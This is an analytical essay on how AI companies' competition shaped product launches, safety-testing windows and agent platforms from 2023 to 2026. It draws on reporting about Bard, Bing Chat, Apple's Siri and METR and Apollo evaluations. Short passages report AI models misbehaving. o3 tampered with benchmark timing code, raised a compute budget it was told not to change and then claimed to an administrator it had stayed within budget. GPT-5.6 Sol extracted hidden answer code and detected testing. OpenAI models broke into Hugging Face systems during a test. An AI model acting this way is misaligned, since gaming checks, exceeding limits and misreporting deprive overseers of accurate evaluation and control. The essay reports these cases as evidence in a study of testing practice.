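The more serious objections came from inside the company. Alba and Love reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that, before Bard's public release, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar" and another asked the company not to launch it. According to their sources, Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews of AI products for ethical problems, overruled a risk evaluation in which team members had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai instead said that senior managers had made the decision after seeing an expanded list of risks, and that they had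 approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards and warnings.

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. The staff objections are better evidence for the criticism of racing than the telescope error is, because they show what some of the company's own reviewers wanted before launch. They don't prove that more time would have fixed the problem, since language models still invented facts years later. A company that waited for a model that never invented facts would have released nothing. The disagreement was about whether calling Bard an experiment gave users enough protection.

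### Microsoft releases a chatbot in Bing

Microsoft released a preview of its chatbot, which combined an OpenAI model with search results, to a limited group on the day it announced the product. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." His remark ties the launch to a rival more directly than the timing of the announcements does, but it does not show that Microsoft shortened its tests.

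A little over a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that people in more than 169 countries were trying the product. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* noted that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft hadn't intended.

During a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, Bing Chat declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also made ordinary mistakes. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes an answer in which the chatbot claimed both that the American football player Patrick Mahomes had won one Super Bowl and that he had won two.

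Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so an odd answer can affect the next one and the conversation can get steadily worse.

Later in February, Microsoft limited each conversation to six turns, each a question and its answer. It also let users choose between "precise", "balanced" and "creative" replies. The limit ended most conversations before they reached the length at which the trouble usually appeared, but it did not fix the model. Microsoft said from the start that it planned to raise the limit.

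By May, Microsoft was presenting the early release as a success, writing that putting Bing into preview to learn from "real-world testing and feedback" had been critical (Microsoft, 2023). The claim has some merit, because some faults only appear in real use and Microsoft could change a chatbot on its own servers within days.

But long conversations are easy to test. A few employees could have asked the chatbot 20 questions in a row, or a program could have held thousands of such conversations overnight. Microsoft either did not run enough of these tests or launched despite the results. In both cases, the public encountered the problem before the company set a limit.

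### Apple advertises a Siri that it could not deliver

By 2024, Apple's competitors had been selling AI assistants for more than a year, but Siri could still do little more than set timers, send messages and answer simple questions. Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, at its annual developer conference on 10 June 2024.

Apple (2024) promised that Siri would take "hundreds of new actions in and across" apps. A user could ask, "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer, Siri would have to search the user's emails and texts for the flight number, ignoring past trips, and then look up the current arrival time. This would have made Siri an agent with access to some of the most private information people keep.

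Apple was vague about the release date, saying that Apple Intelligence would arrive in the autumn as a beta, or trial version, and that "some features" would follow over the next year. It described Siri's new abilities mostly in the future tense, but wrote in one picture caption that Siri "can now" take the new actions.

Apple then advertised the new Siri features to sell the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. Only the iPhone 15 Pro models and the iPhone 16 range could run them, so most iPhone owners would need a new phone. This gave customers a reason to buy immediately, and those who did paid Apple before it had finished the new Siri. In the usual theory, a preannouncement persuades customers to wait.

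On 7 March 2025, Apple said that the features would "take us longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) quotes the full statement. Apple also withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months.

In leaked remarks from an internal meeting, a Siri manager named Walker told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Willison (2025). Someone who made five requests a day would have had one or two fail. Walker said the features weren't ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse".

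Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, explained the delay in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* in June 2025. Apple had two designs for the new Siri. The first was working when Apple presented it in 2024, and the company was highly confident of releasing it by December or, failing that, by the following spring. Engineers spent months improving it, but it never became reliable enough, so they moved to the second design. When Apple was advertising the features in September, its own best estimate was therefore that they were three months from release.

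Federighi and the marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the 2024 presentation had been a sham. Joswiak rejected the word "demoware", meaning software that works only in a demonstration. But Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* pointed out that Apple did not let journalists try either design. They had to take the company's word. Even if the first version worked, Apple may still have been wrong to advertise it.

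Federighi also said Apple had announced the features so early because "we knew the world wanted a really complete picture" of its plans for AI. Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, thought Apple would have waited another year if the industry and Wall Street hadn't been in the middle of an AI mania. This is an outsider's judgement, but it fits Federighi's account and Apple's history of rarely announcing products far in advance. Gruber could name only a few earlier delays of this kind, including a wireless charger that Apple cancelled in 2019.

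Apple finally released the features on 14 September 2026 as Siri AI, part of the iPhone software iOS 27. Its Siri chief, Mike Rockwell, said that the company had torn down the old assistant and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple trained the new system with the help of Gemini models from Google, a competitor, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The assistant was still in beta at release. Apple had planned to leave out the European Union and China at first while it worked with regulators, and users there still had problems at launch (Holt, 2026, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*).

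Buyers had meanwhile sued Apple for false advertising and unfair competition in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group of customers. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle it. The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *A settlement website has been launched for Apple’s $250 million class action*). They can claim until 21 December 2026. The payment is $25 to $95 per device, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026).

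### Comparing the harms

Apple's customers lost money, or at least did not get everything they had paid for. A payment of $25 is about 3% of the price of an $800 phone. Tsai (2026) observed in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* that returning the phone months later wouldn't have helped much either, because most buyers no longer had their old phone. Still, a court can measure this kind of harm in money, and the people harmed can claim compensation.

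Bing's early users paid nothing, and most were probably amused or annoyed rather than hurt. But Microsoft could not know who would talk to the chatbot or in what state of mind, which made the risk harder to measure. A lonely or unwell person might have taken seriously a declaration of love that a journalist could laugh off. Bard's errors were a milder version of the same problem. The telescope mistake harmed Google's shareholders more than anyone else, but false medical or safety advice could have harmed users.

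Apple could have done much more damage by releasing the new Siri as promised, because it was supposed to read people's messages and act for them, while Bing's chatbot could mostly only talk. Gruber gave the example of someone who trusts Siri's answer and arrives at the airport three hours after their mother has landed. Prompt injection was another danger. In another post, Willison (2025) guessed that it was one reason for the delay, since the new Siri would combine private data, the power to act and messages from strangers. Apple cited only quality. Whatever its motive, Apple accepted bad publicity and a lawsuit instead of giving customers an agent that failed at least one time in five.

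Competition seems to have affected what Apple announced much more than what it released. Apple was behind and had publicly promised a date, but it still held the product back. Its decision does not fit the simplest version of the criticism, that a company that falls behind stops testing. But Apple could wait more easily than most of its competitors because people kept buying iPhones. A start-up whose only product was an assistant might have released the first design and called it a preview.

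The financial penalties did little to discourage early announcements. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, so the settlement cost it roughly five hours of revenue. Alphabet lost far more on paper, but part of that loss was a penalty for being slow. Damage to a company's credibility may be a better deterrent. After the delay, Federighi said Apple would not give another release date until the new Siri was ready for people to try. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI that June, developers could test it the same day.

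## Less testing time and late safety reports, 2024 to 2026

Apple could delay Siri for two years and keep selling phones. OpenAI and Anthropic can't delay launches as easily, so if competition reduces testing anywhere, it should reduce the time these two companies give testers before a launch. Developers rarely publish how long their own staff test a model, but outside testers often report when they got access and when they had to stop.

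miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered such dates with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. Most of the figures below come from that list. Besides METR, the testers include the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of dangerous biology.

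| Model and release | Testers | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff, on catastrophic risks | About one week |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| o3, April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than a week |
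| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table mixes different kinds of tester, and many launches have no published figure. Still, testing time fell most between GPT-4 and the models of 2024. Since then it has varied between a few days and about three weeks, with no steady trend.

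### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT started the present race. In April 2025, GPT-4 testers told the *Financial Times* that they had six months to test the model and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).

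OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its developer conference. Three people familiar with the launch said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, the *Washington Post* reported that July. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

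This was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A member of the preparedness team told the paper that one week had been enough to finish the evaluations, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had expected this and agreed on a fallback plan with senior executives in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. Staff held dry runs for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results.

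A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. The fallback plan partly supports this, since a bad result would not have forced executives to choose between the launch date and safety. But the plan only protected against dangers that testers could find within a week. The case is unusually well documented because an OpenAI representative agreed that the launch date had compressed the tests and said the team had resolved not to do it again. The evidence linking the date to Google's conference is much weaker, because the report does not mention the conference and nobody in it says why OpenAI's leaders picked that date.

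The single week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, who tested successive versions from early March to late June. They spent much of their effort on GPT-4o's ability to hold spoken conversations, which OpenAI held back at launch. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's own voice, a fault that could have frightened users or helped fraudsters. OpenAI took extra time over speech, the riskiest new feature, and used it to build a filter that compares the model's voice with the approved one and cuts off the conversation if they differ.

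The system card itself carries the date 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

### What testers said about o3

Six days before OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* recounts that one person testing o3 at the time said the company wanted it out faster because demand had grown, and called this "a recipe for disaster". The sources blamed the shorter testing on OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

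METR had more time than these testers. It got an earlier version of o3 three weeks before release. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that METR's work lasted 15 days, and counting only working days may explain the difference. METR still described the period as short and warned that "more thorough evaluations are likely to reveal additional capabilities or risk-relevant observations".

Despite having limited time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of task attempts. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the code that measured the speed. Apollo Research gave the model a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the budget. Pattern Labs tested hacking ability and concluded that o3 would give only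 limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. American and British government institutes also had early access.

METR did not think its results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. But o3 did better than METR had projected from earlier models, and longer testing matters most for models that exceed expectations.

### What a short window costs

GPT-4's testers found abilities in the third month that they would have missed if they had stopped after a week. A model's dangerous knowledge may appear only after an expert breaks a problem into steps and supplies tools the model lacks.

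Testers also need time to find out why a model failed. An agent may fail a task because the task is beyond it, or because the test software has a fault that the tester could easily fix. Before a launch, a developer most needs to know the upper limit of what a model can do. METR found no ability in o1-preview beyond that of the best public models, but six days were not enough to set an upper limit with confidence.

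A later case shows how large such errors can be. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After its staff read through failed attempts and removed seven faulty or unclear tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes. The difference did not affect the conclusion about risk, but it might have for a model close to a danger threshold.

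For outside testers, a week of ordinary access also rules out fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it knows the subject well. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals and add specialist material, so testers see what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company might not be keeping its commitments to test its most advanced models in this way. Four months after o3, OpenAI did run such tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the review took several weeks, the comments changed the final tests, and few organisations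 outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat the tests.

Testers who start before training ends also risk testing the wrong model. METR's diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how changing versions can use up a two-week testing window.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets an early version |
| 7 November | METR gets a second version |
| 11 November | OpenAI says the second version is final |
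| 12 November | OpenAI says a bug may have affected the results and METR should ideally run the tests again |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a draft of its report |
| 19 November | METR publishes the report |

METR collected nearly all its published results after the bug notice, when it had two days left before the draft. It could do this because most of its tests run automatically. A group that relied on manual testing by biologists or hackers would have had to use the earlier results or give up.

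Apollo Research received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment.

### OpenAI's replies

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded to the *Financial Times* by saying that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to automated tools and to tests on "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. It answered the complaint that testers saw earlier versions by saying that these were "basically identical" to the released ones.

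Automation can make up for shorter testing periods when the tests already exist, and METR's quick repeat in November shows that even complicated agent tests can run in days. It is much less useful for finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, which was the difficulty with GPT-4. OpenAI's tools also do little for outside testers, who have to use their own. The company could settle much of the argument by giving a new team one week with GPT-4 and the automated tools, then checking whether they found what the first testers needed two months to find. OpenAI's replies, as reported by City AM and JikGuard, include no such comparison.

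The answer about versions is harder to judge. In the o3 system card, OpenAI says outside assessors received early versions as well as the final candidates, though METR evaluated earlier ones. ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle test for AI models, said OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 differed from the preview it tested in December 2024. That preview was four months old and the puzzles had nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't contradict "basically identical". But it does mean that a result for "o3" is of little use unless the tester specifies the version. A developer can also demonstrate that two versions behave identically by repeating a sample of the outside tests on the final model and publishing both sets of scores.

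OpenAI's later actions were a better reply. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and by November 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers access to models without safeguards and to the models' written reasoning.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Three launches in 2025 drew complaints because the developer had published no safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said that the model was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within a week Google had opened the model to anyone with a free Gemini account, which made this defence less convincing than it would have been for a small trial. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family in June.

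In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. The signatories had promised to be open about how they test models and whether outsiders take part. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The lawmakers had a stronger case that Google had broken the spirit of the commitments than the wording, because the commitments set no deadline for a report.

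OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025, two days before o3, without a system card. It said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. This is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to introduce new ones. It is less convincing for ordinary faults, because developers were going to build products on GPT-4.1, and a model can be easier to trick than its predecessor without being more capable. OpenAI never issued a full card, but in May it opened a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1's results on harmful requests and attempts to get around the safeguards.

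xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after the company's chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. There was no model card, and Swan notes that xAI had not published one for Grok 3 either. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. The card came on 20 August, six weeks after launch. In it, xAI reported that Grok 4 had beaten human experts on a test of practical virology, and described filters that were meant to block dangerous requests in biology and chemistry. Customers and governments would have wanted to know this in July.

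Independent testing after a release can partly make up for shorter company testing or a late safety report. METR (2025) evaluated both Grok 4 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that summer. But testing the public version cannot show what the company knew when it decided to launch.

A late safety report is better evidence that a company put a low priority on publishing than that it skipped tests, because writing up finished tests takes much less work than running them. METR and OpenAI both published reports on GPT-5 the day it came out, so a same-day report is possible for a major model.

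### Testers' working conditions in 2026

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual testing window was still days rather than weeks by January 2026. A voluntary code that accompanies the European Union's AI law treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of that.

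In July, some testers told Axios that their testing time was still shrinking. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that several testing groups often have to share one connection to the model, with a usage limit that they reach before they finish.

Such a cap can weaken testing as much as a short deadline. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a tester is allowed 100 attempts a day. The tester has about a 50% chance of seeing the behavior within seven days, and about 86% within 20 days. With 1,000 attempts a day, the chance within seven days would be 99.9%. A developer that can't give testers more time could therefore help them find rare faults by allowing more attempts per day.

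Good tests have also become expensive. Longer tasks use more computing power, and the best models now score so highly on many older tests that the scores no longer separate them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test that would require models to find and exploit unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal would have had to buy such flaws on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

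The models also make testing harder. They cheat more often and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had given METR the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, far better access than METR had to o3. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the attempts in which it cheated.

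| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Instead, it concluded from the general trend and other scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The open cheating somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a later model that seemed to behave perfectly, because such a model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

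### What competition explains

If GPT-5.6 Sol had had no competitors and OpenAI had given METR another month, METR might have written new tasks that were harder to cheat on. The model would still have searched for loopholes and detected that it was being tested, and the price of unpublished software flaws would have been the same. These problems come from the models' growing ability, so a company without competitors would face them too.

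Testers can start on the final model only when training ends, and they have to stop when the company launches it. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers lose those days. GPT-4o's testers were waiting to start "the moment we have the model". A developer could protect testing time by finishing the model earlier or delaying the launch, but it would lose time to its rivals either way. Competition therefore harms testing mainly by making launch dates hard to move.

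Frequent releases are a more innocent explanation for some of the fall in testing time since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within nine months in 2025. If each had been tested for six months, most would have been obsolete before anyone could use them. A small step from a well-tested model also needs less scrutiny than a large one, and METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on that basis. This argument doesn't cover o3, which was ahead of the trend, and competition is one reason developers release models so often.

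Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a clear leader will test properly and that close rivals will cut corners. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fit this prediction well. GPT-5 doesn't, because OpenAI gave METR more time in August 2025 than it had given it in February, even though its rivals were no further behind. Public criticism may have been the reason, or OpenAI may have budgeted more for testing because the launch was bigger.

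Companies also have internal reasons for capping testers' usage and giving them access late. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer outside tests take up staff time and that deeper access could leak trade secrets. They think developers can manage both problems with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a single staff contact for testers. Computing power is also scarce, though a company that caps testers' usage is choosing to use that power for customers or for training its next model.

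Testers may understate these problems because they depend on the companies they assess. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios. OpenAI's contracts let it review and approve what testers publish about unreleased models. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free access. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR also deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although such comparisons are what a customer or regulator would most like to see.

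Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training instead of right before launch. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test that July, which showed that a model can do harm before customers use it. Earlier testing would also make the time available for testing depend less on the launch date. But outsiders would have to examine unfinished models, and developers already worry about the secrets that testers could learn from finished ones.

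## The agent platform launches of May 2025 and April 2026

Testers such as METR mostly examine models, but businesses often buy a model as part of an agent platform. The biggest AI companies released competing platforms in the week of 19 May 2025 and again on 22 April 2026. They had several reasons to launch early. It is much harder to show that any of them sacrificed testing to do so, partly because they published very little about how they tested agents.

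OpenAI had made an early attempt at an agent platform in November 2023 with custom GPTs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new ‘workspace agents’ to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) describes these as specialised versions of ChatGPT that people can make without writing code. A user wrote instructions, uploaded files and could connect the GPT to outside services. OpenAI promised to open a GPT store later that month but did not open it until January 2024. Most GPTs answered a question and then stopped, so they were closer to saved instructions than to agents. But they gave customers a reason to keep their work inside ChatGPT, and later platforms added many more reasons to do so.

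### Four companies in one week

Microsoft went first, at its Build conference on Monday 19 May 2025. It declared that "we've entered the era of AI agents" (Microsoft, 2025) and announced more than 50 AI tools (VentureBeat, *Microsoft announces over 50 AI tools to build the agentic web*, 2025). Google's I/O conference began on Tuesday, OpenAI updated its developer tools on Wednesday, and Anthropic held its first developer conference on Thursday.

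In the table, "generally available" means that a company offers the product for ordinary business use and no longer calls it a trial. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software use a model.

| Date | Company and product | Status that day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Microsoft: Foundry Agent Service, for building and running agents | Generally available |
| 19 May | Microsoft: Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own identity | Preview |
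| 20 May | Google: support in the Gemini API for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools | Usable |
| 20 May | Google: Project Mariner's tools for operating a computer | Selected testers only; wider release promised for the summer |
| 20 May | Google: Agent Mode in the Gemini app | Promised, "coming soon" |
| 21 May | OpenAI: MCP support and new tools in the Responses API | Usable |
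| 22 May | Anthropic: the coding agent Claude Code | Generally available |
| 22 May | Anthropic: code execution, an MCP connector, file storage and longer caching in its API | Usable |

Most of these products worked at launch. Google's Agent Mode is the clearest exception. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, said the agent would look for flats on sites like Zillow, adjust the search filters and book a viewing. Google gave no date and called the coming version experimental. This was a much weaker promise than the one Apple had used to sell phones the year before. Google's tools for operating a computer reached developers in general as a preview in October 2025, a few weeks later than promised.

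Microsoft was already selling businesses a finished service for running agents while its identity system, one of the main tools for keeping track of them, was still a preview. Microsoft said the identity system would help businesses avoid "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of its agents and what they can reach. The order was awkward, although customers could use other security controls in the meantime and a preview is a reasonable way to test an identity system.

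The companies were also matching each other's features. Willison, who took live notes at Anthropic's event, thought Anthropic's new file storage sounded similar to OpenAI's, and had hoped the company would add the automatic caching that OpenAI and Google already offered. Constellation Research's *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack* described the event as a sign that model developers were expanding into the software around their models.

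### 22 April 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic was the first to launch, with a public beta of Claude Managed Agents. The Tech Outlook's *Claude introduces Managed Agents; Available in public beta on the Claude platform* (2026) quotes the company's 8 April announcement. Customers define an agent's tasks, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. Anthropic also supplies the harness, the software around a model that decides when to call a tool and how to recover from an error. In *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promised to get customers from prototype to launch in days instead of months.

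Three competitors launched products on the same day two weeks later.

| Date | Company and product | Status that day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Anthropic: Claude Managed Agents | Public beta |
| 8 April | Anthropic: agents that direct other agents or check their own results | Research preview, on request |
| 22 April | Google: Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Identity system generally available, most other parts in preview |
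| 22 April | OpenAI: workspace agents in ChatGPT | Research preview for business and education customers |
| 22 April | Microsoft: a new version of hosted agents in Foundry | Public preview |

Google's platform combined its existing service for building AI applications, Vertex AI, with new tools for managing agents. OpenAI's agents were for office teams. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a team describes a job it does often and ChatGPT builds a shared agent to do it. The agent can work on a schedule or take requests in the chat program Slack. One of OpenAI's own agents researches potential customers and drafts emails to them. Microsoft's hosted agents were for developers who had already written an agent and needed somewhere safe to run it.

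Customers could try all of these products, but they varied widely in readiness and most were unfinished. Google's main announcement bundled many parts, and Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) warned that most were still in preview. OpenAI released what it called a research preview of workspace agents and planned to start charging for them two weeks later, on 6 May. They later became generally available.

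Microsoft was more careful about dates. In a June recap, Microsoft (2026) expected hosted agents to become generally available by early July. They became available on 9 July, according to its September roundup (Microsoft, 2026). The release came 78 days after the April announcement and about eight months after Microsoft first showed a preview.

Microsoft's *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) calls it "unsafe" for agents from different customers to share a container, a walled-off space on a server, because they write files, run code and hold passwords. The April version gave each session its own virtual machine, which Microsoft presented as one of the main changes from the November preview. Google also added controls late. TWIML AI's *Google Cloud Next 26 Recap* (2026) recounts that Google introduced its agent builder in 2024 and rebuilt it in 2025, but added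 most of the operational layer "the platform has been missing" only in 2026, such as a registry of agents and a way to detect unusual behaviour.

This is the best evidence from these launches for the criticism that companies release products first and make them safe later, but it concerns controls, not the length of any test. Some of the need for these controls may have arisen only once businesses were using agents. Forrester reports Pichai saying that businesses had asked a year earlier whether they could build an agent, and now asked how to manage thousands of them.

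### Coincidence or a reaction to rivals?

The May 2025 launches clustered largely because Microsoft and Google hold regular spring conferences. Anthropic had no such tradition, so it could have chosen another week. It may have wanted to be compared directly with Google, or simply to reach developers and journalists who were already in the San Francisco area.

OpenAI had no conference that week. Its main new feature was support for MCP. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in March that this was coming, so it was not a sudden response to Microsoft or Google. OpenAI could still have chosen the day to draw some attention away from its rivals.

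The April 2026 date is more suspicious. Google was opening its Cloud Next conference, and SiliconANGLE's *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026) covered the launch at 8 a.m. New York time. Microsoft's Build was still about six weeks away, and OpenAI's post mentions no event, so both companies could have launched on almost any other day.

But companies now release agent products so often that some releases will coincide by chance. Suppose four rivals each release one every two weeks, on a random working day. The chance that at least two of them release one on the day of a particular keynote is about 5%. With four big conferences a year, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 19%. So the overlap on 22 April is only mildly surprising.

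Microsoft and OpenAI also showed little sign of rushing. Two weeks was too short to build a platform in response to Anthropic, and Microsoft had been working on its product since at least the previous autumn. Both companies labeled their products previews, which let them launch on a chosen day without finishing everything first. None of the posts mentions a shortened test.

Pichai linked competition to speed more directly, although he was talking about models. He said that Google used to save its best models for I/O but was now just as likely to release one "on a Tuesday in March", and that it was "shipping faster than ever". Google had recently released Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, three weeks before it published the model card. Waiting for the conference had given staff a date by which they could prepare the documents.

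### Why companies want their platform in use early

Few software companies will rewrite the same agent for every platform, so platforms compete for developers before most customers have chosen. Google told its 2025 audience that more than 7 million developers were building with Gemini, five times as many as a year earlier. In 2026 it offered agents from companies such as Oracle and Workday in a marketplace. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) reports that Google was spending $750 million on its network of partners. OpenAI made workspace agents free for the first two weeks.

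Launching a platform early and then changing it can annoy the developers a company wants to attract. People who adopted Google's 2024 tools faced a redesign in 2025 that focused on writing code, and another large expansion in 2026. People who had built GPTs with OpenAI's tools faced less disruption, because the company kept GPTs running and promised an easy way to turn them into workspace agents.

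A platform can win a customer more cheaply before the customer has built any agents, because moving agents to another platform is expensive. For example, a business with 40 agents that each take 30 hours to move, at $100 an hour, would spend $120,000 to switch. If a rival charged $3,000 a month less for the same service, the business would need 40 months to recover that, while a business with no agents would save money from the first month.

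Connectors, which link an agent to other software, cause part of this lock-in. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Previews Cloud-Hosted Foundry MCP Server for AI Agent Development* (2025) reports that Microsoft advertised compatibility with more than 1,400 business systems, and a business has to set up permissions for each one it uses. Stored data adds to the lock-in. An agent that has learned over several months which figures a manager wants in a weekly report is more useful than a new one. In *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), promoted a "Memory Bank" that would let agents recall project histories over months. Google Cloud has good reason to promote this feature, because a customer who leaves may have to start again without that memory.

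Microsoft promised "No lock-in" for its hosted agents. That is fair for models and programming tools, since a developer can run an agent on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's models and write it with a rival's software kit. But in the same post, Microsoft also promotes links to the customer's Microsoft 365 data, an identity for every agent in Microsoft's directory, and delivery through Teams. A customer who uses these features could replace the model quickly and still find it hard to leave Microsoft.

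Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice by limiting Managed Agents to Claude. It argued that a harness built for its own models gets better results. In its internal tests of one kind of task, producing structured files, the success rate was up to 10 percentage points higher than with a standard loop. That may be a good reason to use the product, but a customer who wants another developer's model has to replace the harness too.

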